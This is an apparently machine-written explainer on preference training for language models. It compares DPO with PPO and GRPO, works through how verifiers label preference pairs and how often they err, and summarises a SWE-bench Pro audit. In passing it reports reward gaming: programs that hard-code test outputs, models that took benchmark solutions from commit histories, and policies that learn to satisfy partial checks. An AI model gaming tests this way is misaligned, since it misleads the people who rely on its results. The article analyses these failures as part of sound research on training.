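# Preference data from verifiers and from people: when to train with DPO and when with online reinforcement learning

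## Preference pairs, and how DPO and PPO learn from them

Preference training is a stage in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Both steps train the model to imitate text, while preference training uses comparisons between answers. A person or a program judges which of two answers is better, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the better one become more probable.

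Preference data consists of preference pairs, each a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). The mark can come from a person or from a verifier, which is a program or model that checks a response against a criterion, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, and returns pass or fail. A verifier-labelled pair combines a response that passed with one that failed. One reason to collect comparisons is that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). People can also rank several responses at once, which gives a pair for every two responses ranked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which labellers ranked between four and nine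 responses to each prompt, with a ranking of nine giving 36 pairs.

Developers do much of their training on preference pairs with one of two methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model on the pairs with a classification loss. The older method fits a separate scoring model to the pairs, then uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, to raise the scores of the language model's own responses. A common rule of thumb is to use DPO when clean pairs already exist and PPO when somebody will be judging responses while the model trains. Whether this rule makes sense depends on what each method does with a pair, and the two methods are more similar than the rule implies.

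### From comparisons to a score

Both methods usually start from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of how comparisons come about. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

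Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the better response wins about 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the DPO derivation depends on this.

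The model suits judges who may give different verdicts on the same pair. It is an awkward fit for a verifier that returns the same verdict every time, because the preference probability would have to be 1, and $\sigma$ reaches 1 only when the gap is infinite.

Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them with a reward model, which is fitted to preference pairs and gives any response a numerical score. To build the reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI removed the final layer of a fine-tuned language model and trained the model to output one number instead of text. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r))$, averaged over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one and $\phi$ is the reward model's parameters. The loss is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one.

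It would be natural to train the language model to score as highly as possible and leave it there. The trouble is that a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was fitted to. Push hard enough, and the language model can end up in places where the scores are high and wrong, or can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore charge for departure from the starting point. Call the language model in training the policy, $\pi$, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and call a frozen copy of the starting model the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The shared objective is then

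$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

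### The DPO loss

PPO attacks this objective by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that it has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training derives this result. Flipping the sign of the objective and dividing by $\beta$ leaves the KL divergence between the policy and this reweighted distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is the reweighted distribution. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one has a reward higher by 1, the optimal policy puts 73% on the better answer when $\beta = 1$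 and more than 99.99% when $\beta = 0.1$.

The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$, the factor that makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards counts, both responses answer the same prompt, and so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Everything left is something a computer can evaluate. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, ask for the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable, and the DPO loss appears:

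$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of a response, and the average runs over the preference pairs. This is the reward model's loss with $\beta h_\theta$ in place of the score. DPO therefore fits a reward model too, encoded in the policy's own weights.

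Suppose that partway through training the log-ratio of the chosen response is +2, so the policy gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does, and the log-ratio of the rejected response is −1, or about 0.37 times. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. Then $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.55$, down from $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ before training, when both log-ratios were zero. The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaled by $\beta$ times a weight of $\sigma(-0.3) \approx 0.43$. This weight would be above one half if the margin were negative, and close to zero if it were large and positive.

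Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss, because the loss depends only on the gap between them. Lambert warns that training can widen this gap while making the chosen response less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. The exact solution also describes an ideal end point that real training does not reach. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that DPO does not guarantee how much a lower loss will raise the expected reward.

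### A step of PPO and a step of GRPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO with simulated robots and Atari games in mind (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). It alternates between collecting fresh samples from the current policy and making several limited updates on them. When the policy is a language model, a step begins with a prompt and a response the policy has just written. The reward model scores the response. The training code subtracts the KL penalty token by token and compares the remaining reward with the prediction of a value function, another model that estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the text. The difference is the advantage, $\hat{A}$, which measures how much better or worse the response turned out than expected.

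Take a simplified example that treats the response as a single move. The reward model gives a score of 2.0. The log-ratios to the reference model add up to 5 over the response, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.5 and the net reward 1.5. The value function predicted 1.0. The advantage is +0.5, and every token of the response should become somewhat more probable. How much more is the business of PPO's clipped objective,

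$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

in which $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the response was sampled, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. A token that had probability 0.10 earns credit for rising to 0.12, where the objective stands at $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. At 0.15 the objective is still 0.6, so nothing pulls the token further on this batch. The limit matters a good deal. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

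The value function takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically another model about the size of the policy. It is also hard to train when the only score arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

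Suppose a verifier gives each correct response a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, and the policy writes eight responses to a mathematics problem, two of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, in the population form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, including useless tokens in a correct solution and sound ones in a failed attempt. The update then uses the same clipping as PPO.

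The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces large advantages for prompts with nearly uniform verdicts, because their deviation is small. A correct response would get about +2.65 if it were the only one in eight, but +1 if half were correct. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no signal. DPO has the same problem, since a verifier can't label a preference pair when every response to a prompt gets the same verdict. Lanchantin and colleagues skip such prompts.

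GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports that GRPO implementations often set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier's verdict is the reward.) In DPO, $\beta$ can't be zero because the loss would be constant.

### Four choices that people run together

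People often use "DPO" and "PPO" as names for whole approaches to training, which causes much confusion. A developer makes at least four separate decisions: who or what labels the responses, when to label them, which model writes them, and which loss turns the labels into an update. Recent surveys have begun to separate these decisions too. For example, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides the construction of training data into producing responses, judging them, and converting the judgements into a form that a loss can use.

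Neither DPO nor PPO requires labels from a particular source. The DPO loss depends on which response was labeled better, regardless of who labeled it. Lambert observes that most modern DPO uses labels from a strong language model. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with a learned reward model, though the method is now closely associated with verifiers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version in which a verifier sets the reward to 1 or 0.

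In standard PPO, a reward model scores the new responses generated during training, and people do most of their labelling beforehand. PPO therefore doesn't need queried preferences, which are judgements requested during training on responses the model has just produced. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), a paper on adjusting news content with language models, suggests otherwise when it says that reinforcement learning from human feedback generates new text at each step "which then needs to be annotated by humans/AI". InstructGPT's PPO stage used 31,000 prompts without any human labels. OpenAI sometimes collected fresh comparisons on PPO-trained policies and refit the reward model, but most of its comparisons came from the supervised models that preceded PPO.

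An on-policy response is sampled from the policy in training or from a very recent copy of it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which model wrote the responses from whether the dataset is fixed or still growing. The two often go together, but a fixed dataset may hold responses from the starting model, a stronger model or several others.

Lanchantin and colleagues describe the freshness of responses with a single number, $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates them. In offline training, $s$ is infinite because responses and labels are fixed before training starts. In online training, $s = 1$, so each batch of responses comes from the latest policy, and labels or scores are added during training. Semi-online training lies between the two, and their experiments refreshed the generating model every 5, 10 or 100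 updates. They ran DPO in all three modes.

Online DPO uses the standard DPO loss. The policy generates several responses, a judge marks a better and a worse one, the loss updates the policy, and the cycle repeats. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses a language model as the judge. Online AI feedback does the same because asking people at every step would cost too much, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues used a verifier and drew the chosen response at random from the correct answers and the rejected one from the incorrect answers.

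The table sets some of these combinations side by side.

| Work | Who or what labels | When | Who wrote the responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, standard recipe | People | Before training | Reference model | DPO |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Language model | During training | Current or recent policy | DPO |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, online mathematics runs | Verifier | During training | Current policy | DPO or GRPO |
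| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Reward model fitted to people's rankings | Rankings mostly before PPO, scores during it | Current policy | PPO |
| *DeepSeekMath* | Reward model | During training | Current policy | GRPO |

This freedom has limits, because training on fresh responses always requires a judge that is available to label them, even if that judge is a reward model built months ago. PPO and GRPO are also more restrictive than DPO, which accepts pairs from any source. PPO's probability ratio corrects for responses that are a few updates old, and its clipping limits the correction, but neither makes PPO suitable for learning from an archive of responses from other sources. The usual association of DPO with fixed data and PPO with fresh responses is therefore only partly justified. A fixed archive favours DPO, but an available judge leaves the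 choice of loss open.

### The rule and the reasons for it

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives nearly the same rule of thumb, recommending PPO when the model has to explore online and DPO when it can learn offline from existing feedback. Its example is a clinical advice system with an automatic safety critic. Recommendations that score at least 0.7 count as chosen and the others as rejected, so ordinary operation produces preference pairs without extra work, and DPO is the obvious way to train on them. In its fuller form, the rule is to use DPO when the pairs already exist and are clean, and PPO when preferences are gathered by querying a judge during training.

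Several of the reasons for choosing DPO are practical. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes that DPO doesn't require fitting a reward model, training a value model, or generating responses during training, which is usually slow. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a poor reward model can greatly affect the policy trained against it. If the preference pairs are sound and already paid for, these extra steps seem to add cost and a new source of error.

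The case for PPO rests on the limits of a fixed dataset. Lambert thinks DPO has a slightly lower ceiling because, as ordinarily used, it can learn only from the responses in the data. It therefore depends on coverage, which is how well those responses represent the ones a good policy would give. As a policy improves, it starts to write responses that aren't in any pair, and some contain new mistakes. A judge who can look at the new responses can catch those mistakes, so on this view, training only on old pairs when such a judge is available misses useful feedback.

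That argument supports fresh responses more than it supports PPO, since online DPO uses fresh responses too. The demand for clean labels is also a weak reason to prefer PPO. Caution is reasonable with DPO, because it fits whatever labels it receives, and with a fixed dataset no later query will correct a wrong one. But a reward model fitted to the same pairs learns from the same errors through the same kind of loss, and PPO then optimises against that model. Even a verifier's labels contain errors, so how clean labels are is a matter of degree.

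An experiment could settle this by training with both losses, using the same judge and responses sampled equally recently from the model being trained. If PPO or GRPO still did much better than DPO, the rule would be right that the algorithm matters. If most of the advantage disappeared, the rule would be advice about when to collect data rather than which algorithm to use.

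## Labelling pairs with a verifier

To make verifier-labelled pairs, a developer has the model write $n$ responses to each prompt, runs the verifier on each response, and pairs those that pass with those that fail. The developer skips any prompt whose responses all pass or all fail.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this procedure on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, and a solution passed if its final answer matched the answer key. The researchers made ten pairs per problem by going through the list of passing solutions and the list of failing ones in parallel, restarting a list whenever it ran out. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs for each round of training. *V-STaR* (2024) draws its pairs from all combinations of correct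 and incorrect solutions, so two passing and six failing solutions give twelve pairs. Those twelve pairs contain only eight different solutions, and a solution that passed by mistake would be the chosen response in six of the pairs.

### How many prompts give a pair

Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and the verifier makes no mistakes. All $n$ responses pass with probability $p^n$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the prompt gives at least one pair is therefore

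$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

With eight responses, this yield is 83% at $p = 0.2$ and 15% at $p = 0.02$. It is also 15% at $p = 0.98$, so very easy prompts are as wasteful as very hard ones. Sampling more responses raises the yield, but at $p = 0.02$ it would take 89 responses per prompt to reach 83%.

Putting a dataset's average accuracy into the formula overestimates the yield, because prompts differ in difficulty. If half the prompts have $p = 0.02$ and half have $p = 0.38$, the average is still 0.2 but the yield is 56%. If the model always solves a fifth of the prompts and never solves the others, the yield is zero. It is safer to run a few hundred prompts and count how many yield a pair.

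Some developers use reference answers to form pairs when the model produces no good answer of its own. Pang and colleagues added the human-written solution to each problem's set of passing answers, so even a problem the model never solved could give pairs. They also raised the sampling temperature (the randomness of the model's choices) from 0.8 to 1.3 in later rounds to try to get enough wrong answers. *LoV3D* (2026) describes a model that interprets brain scans. It scores four candidate reports and pairs the best with the worst, but uses the reference report in place of the best if that one scores too low. Because the reference and the model's own answer have different writers, the model can lower its loss by copying the reference's style, whether or not it gets more answers right.

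When each response faces several checks, partial success can also provide pairs from hard prompts. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) ranks one response above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. A program that passes tests 1 and 2 beats one that passes only test 1. Neither can be compared with a program that passes only test 3, and the method leaves those comparisons out.

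Counting passed tests would give more pairs, but it would also rank programs that succeed at different things. In a toy programming task with 60 checks, Yamashita and colleagues rewarded a policy for the fraction of checks it passed. It passed 98% on average, but it passed the check for one particular input only 0.03% of the time. The policies that learned from their stricter comparisons reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 samples, while a variant that learned only from complete successes did not reach 90% within 512,000.

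### What a pass leaves open

The yield formula assumes a perfect verifier. Real verifiers check something narrower than whether a response is good, and what they miss depends on how they work.

Answer matching compares the final answer with a key. Pang and colleagues say they could check the answer but not the reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancel out passes, as does a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right one time in four. The check can also reject correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the key has 1/3.

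Passing unit tests shows that a program behaved correctly on the inputs tested. The program may still fail on other inputs, or it may have hard-coded the expected outputs. A pass is stronger evidence that the program is correct when the tests cover the task well.

Proof checkers come closest to the ideal. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the verifiers that are effectively sound and complete, meaning that they accept only correct responses and reject only incorrect ones. However, a proof checker checks proofs of formal statements, and somebody has to translate the original problem into such a statement. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof establishes the wrong thing. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models for formal reasoning whose steps software can check, and it reports a verified-correct rate separately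 from ordinary accuracy. In its largest model (27 billion parameters), DPO raised the verified-correct rate by 0.046 over supervised fine-tuning.

A constraint check tests conditions that any correct answer must meet, such as the right format or values within an allowed range, but many wrong answers meet them too. For example, if a logic puzzle asks which of five people owns which house, a checker that only confirms each person has exactly one house will accept most wrong arrangements.

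The remaining kind of verifier uses a language model to judge whether a response, or each claim in it, is correct. This judge can check prose, but it can be fooled by features unrelated to correctness. Cai and colleagues cite work in which judges such as GPT-4o accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. *LoV3D* avoids judging free text by making its model give structured findings, which a program can compare one at a time. The paper explains that "mild hippocampal atrophy" and "no hippocampal atrophy" share most of their words but mean opposite things.

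### Verifiers that can refute but not certify

Many of these checks can show that an answer is wrong, but a pass means only that the check found no error. Xu and colleagues measured this imbalance by comparing verdicts with the true answers. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, before any reinforcement learning.

| Task set | Verifier | Passes that are wrong | Fails that are wrong | Wrong responses caught |
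|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | Public unit tests | 20.7% | 100% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public unit tests | 24.0% | 100% | 89.2% |
| TACO (programming) | Public unit tests | 64.5% | 100% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Constraint checks | 73.0% | 100% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model checking its own answer | 46.3% | 95.8% | 12.5% |

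Nearly all the responses that the verifier fails are wrong, but those it passes range from mostly right to mostly wrong. So in a preference pair, the "rejected" label is reliable, but the "chosen" label may not be. Xu and colleagues therefore trained only on rejected responses. DPO can't do that, because its loss needs a chosen response for every rejected one.

The tests for TACO and CodeContests catch wrong programs almost equally well, but the share of passing programs that are wrong is three times higher on TACO because Qwen3-4B solves TACO problems less often. The figures in the table imply that about 25% of its attempts at CodeContests were correct, compared with only about 6% at TACO. When correct programs are rare, they can be outnumbered by wrong ones even if only a small fraction of the wrong ones pass.

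The 100% figures need some caution because they hold by construction, assuming the public tests check things that a correct program must do. That assumption is reasonable for contest problems, which specify exactly what the program should print for each input. It is much less justified for tests from ordinary software projects.

### The SWE-bench Pro audit

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark that asks models to fix bugs and add features in real code repositories. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* counts a solution as a pass if new tests that failed on the original code now succeed and the existing tests still succeed. People also checked the tests for relevance and for results that change from run to run. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for the older benchmark, but OpenAI withdrew the recommendation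 in July.

The reason was an OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the repository, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

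OpenAI found four main faults, three of which cause correct or reasonable work to fail. Some tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't mention. Some prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce, and others point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth fault is that some tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

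A model can pass a broken task, so the 30% isn't an error rate for individual verdicts. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of tasks are broken, the broken tasks that models pass make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The reviewers also didn't examine the 445 tasks that the filter let through, and some of those may be faulty too. A pass can also mislead if the model copied the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

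People had checked this benchmark, so training tasks collected from repositories in the same way are unlikely to be cleaner. A strict test is particularly troublesome for pairs. Suppose all eight responses fix a bug, but the hidden test requires a function name that only two of them happen to use. The verifier then produces up to twelve pairs of equally good answers, all teaching the model to guess that arbitrary name.

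### From error rates to wrong labels

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it passes, and its false negative rate is the share of right responses it fails. Cai and colleagues treat the verifier as a channel that flips the true verdict with these two probabilities. To work out how many labels are wrong, a developer also needs to know what share of the model's responses are right.

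A model with 20% accuracy that produces 1,000 responses gets 200 right and 800 wrong. A verifier with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10% passes 180 of the right responses and 40 of the wrong ones. About 18% of the 220 chosen responses are therefore wrong, while under 3% of the 780 rejected responses (20 of them) are right. The share of mislabelled responses is seven times higher among the chosen, even though the verifier is twice as likely to make a mistake on a right response as on a wrong one. This is because there are four times as many wrong responses as right ones, and far fewer responses pass than fail.

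If the developer pairs passes and fails at random, about 80% of the pairs rank a right answer above a wrong one. About 18% contain two wrong answers, about 2% contain two right ones, and about 0.5% rank a wrong answer above a right one. Most of the other 20% therefore contain no information about correctness, though they may still teach the model whatever feature got the wrong answer past the verifier.

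The next table keeps the same verifier and changes the model's accuracy. It assumes eight responses per prompt, with every prompt equally hard.

| Accuracy | Prompts giving a pair with a perfect verifier | Prompts giving a pair with this verifier | Chosen responses that are wrong | Rejected responses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 43% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 83% | 86% | 18% | 2.6% |
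| 50% | 99% | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 83% | 92% | 1.4% | 30% |

In the first row, at 2% accuracy, the imperfect verifier gives nearly three times as many usable prompts as a perfect one would. This is dangerous because a developer who tracks only the yield might be pleased, when most of the extra pairs exist because the verifier accepted wrong answers. At 80% accuracy, the main problem is that some of the rejected answers are correct.

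People sometimes confuse these shares with the error rates. Cai and colleagues, for example, cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the responses a rule-based checker rejected were correct. That figure is a share of the rejections, like the last column of the table, so it would change with a stronger or weaker model even if the checker stayed the same.

### Auditing a verifier by hand

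The most direct way to estimate the verifier's error rates is to check some responses by hand. Passes and fails are best sampled separately, since a single random sample from a weak model would contain few passes. If a reviewer checks 200 of each and finds that 36 of the passed responses are wrong and 5 of the failed ones are right, the observed error rates are 18% among passes and 2.5% among fails.

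A sample of 200 leaves real uncertainty. For an observed share $\hat p$ in a sample of size $m$, the Wilson interval is a standard 95% confidence interval that behaves well even when errors are rare:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The confidence interval is about 13% to 24% for wrong answers that passed and 1% to 6% for right answers that failed. Even if 100 checks find no errors, the true share of errors could still be as high as 3% at the same confidence level.

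To recover the verifier's error rates, the developer weights each share by how common the verdict is. If 22% of all responses pass, then incorrect responses that pass make up $0.22 \times 0.18 \approx 4.0\%$ of all responses, and incorrect responses that fail make up $0.78 \times 0.975 \approx 76\%$. The false positive rate is $4.0/(4.0+76) \approx 5\%$, and the same method gives a false negative rate of about 10%. The second estimate is less reliable than it looks, because fails are so numerous that raising the share of them that are mistaken from 1% to 6% raises the false negative rate from about 4% to 20%. A developer who cares about correct answers being rejected needs to check more fails.

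The interval also assumes independent errors. As the SWE-bench Pro audit shows, one faulty test can make every verdict for its prompt unreliable, so ten responses to that prompt may amount to one observation. Taking one response per prompt avoids this. The reviewer should also judge each response before seeing the verifier's verdict. OpenAI's engineers formed their own view from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis.

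Cai and colleagues automate half of this audit during training. They have a small language model recheck a random fraction of the rejected answers, then divide the number of rejections it reverses by that fraction to estimate the total number of false negatives. This takes little enough compute to repeat, but it assumes the second model is correct and doesn't check the accepted answers. Repeating the audit matters because verifier errors depend on what the model being trained writes. Xu and colleagues warn that false acceptances become more common as a policy learns to satisfy partial checks, so an audit of the starting model's responses goes out of date.

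### Pairs from a noisy claim checker

A verifier with a high error rate can still be useful. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERI-DPO, which uses pairs built with a claim checker to train a model to summarise a hospital stay from the patient's records. The checker, an 8-billion-parameter medical language model, labels each claim in a summary as supported by the records, contradicted by them or not addressed. Even its most confident contradiction flags were right only about 29% of the time, against a base rate of 8%, and they caught only 18% of the real contradictions.

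Liu and colleagues therefore compared whole summaries. They made 30 prompts for each of 72 patients, and the starting model wrote eight summaries per prompt. A summary gains 1 point for each supported claim and loses 3 points for each contradicted claim and 0.5 for each unaddressed one. Because a summary could score well by saying very little, the score also adds 0.25 points per claim, up to twelve claims, and subtracts points for repetition and templated filler.

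Two summaries form a pair only if their scores differ by at least 2 points and their claim counts by no more than six. The chosen summary may have at most one confident contradiction flag and two predicted contradictions in all, and the rejected one must have at least one confident flag. These rules left 1,513 pairs from 2,160 prompts. The chosen summaries averaged 0.5 predicted contradictions and the rejected ones 4.8. One flag is weak evidence, but a difference of more than four is harder to explain by chance. Counting across many claims only averages out errors that vary from claim to claim. It won't help if the checker always misreads a certain kind of medication note.

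After DPO training on these pairs, the rate of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the same checker. According to GPT-4o, which wasn't used to build the pairs, the rate fell less, from 11.6% to 6.4%. Two researchers also compared summaries without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the trained model for factual faithfulness in 56 of 100 judgements and the original in 18. The test covered only 20 patients, and the two researchers weren't practising clinicians. On 1,000 patients from a later dataset, the rate measured by GPT-4o fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%.

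The most useful results come from removing parts of the method. Pairing summaries at random removed most of the benefit. Dropping the length, repetition and claim-count controls made the data worse, even though it widened the gap in contradictions predicted by the noisy checker. Without the controls, the chosen summaries had 1.6 fewer claims on average than the rejected ones. The model trained on these pairs scored nearly as well with the original checker (1.6% contradicted, against 1.3% with the controls) but worse with GPT-4o (8.6% against 7.4%), and it repeated itself about five times as much. The rules about flags mattered less, with no clear benefit in the GPT-4o evaluation.

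### Pairing an agent's actions where attempts diverge

VERI-DPO combines many weak verdicts into a single comparison. For an agent that works in many steps, a developer may want to do the reverse and break a long attempt into small comparisons. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes this for an agent that fills in web forms. A checking program passes or fails every action. The training code then groups actions by web address, page content and goal to find places where two attempts took different actions on the same page. An action that passed becomes the chosen response and one that failed becomes the rejected response, with the page and the goal as their shared prompt. In Verma's example, the goal calls for high priority, so the chosen action sets the field to "High" and the rejected action sets it to "Low".

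The simpler alternative is to pair a successful attempt with a failed one. But a failed attempt may contain nineteen sensible actions and one bad one, and DPO would lower the probability of all twenty. Verma estimates that this reduces the success rate by about 6.5%, though the number comes from another method's evaluation and Verma reports no direct comparison.

Step-level pairs can also be scarce, because two attempts must reach an identical page before they diverge. On a site that shows the time or a changing list of items, pages may almost never match exactly. Even when they do, the two attempts can have different histories, so the better action for one may be wrong for the other. The method also needs a verifier that can judge an action on its own. Verma warns that checking only whether a form was submitted, and not the values in it, rewards an agent for completing the wrong task.

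## Labelling pairs with human judgements

Many requests give a verifier nothing to check a response against. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) gives examples from real preference data, including a request for a refried bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" and a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. A program can count the words in each response, but it can't tell whether the recipe is funny or the advice is useful. A person can read two responses to the same request and compare them on those qualities.

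For some questions, the better answer depends on who is asking. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, where one answer drew on facts about the person and the other did not. Under ordinary instructions for using those facts, participants preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the plain one in 41.9%. A language model that saw the same facts predicted the participants' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time.

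### How developers collect comparisons

A rater typically sees a prompt and two responses side by side, then judges which is better and by how much. The instructions have to define "better". According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI screened and trained its labellers for InstructGPT, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. When a request was potentially harmful, labellers put helpfulness first while producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same pair could get opposite labels at the two stages even if every labeller followed the instructions.

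More detailed definitions can raise agreement among raters and still make the labels worse. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to get their raters to agree, but ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions, but would leave broad ideas to the rater's ordinary understanding.

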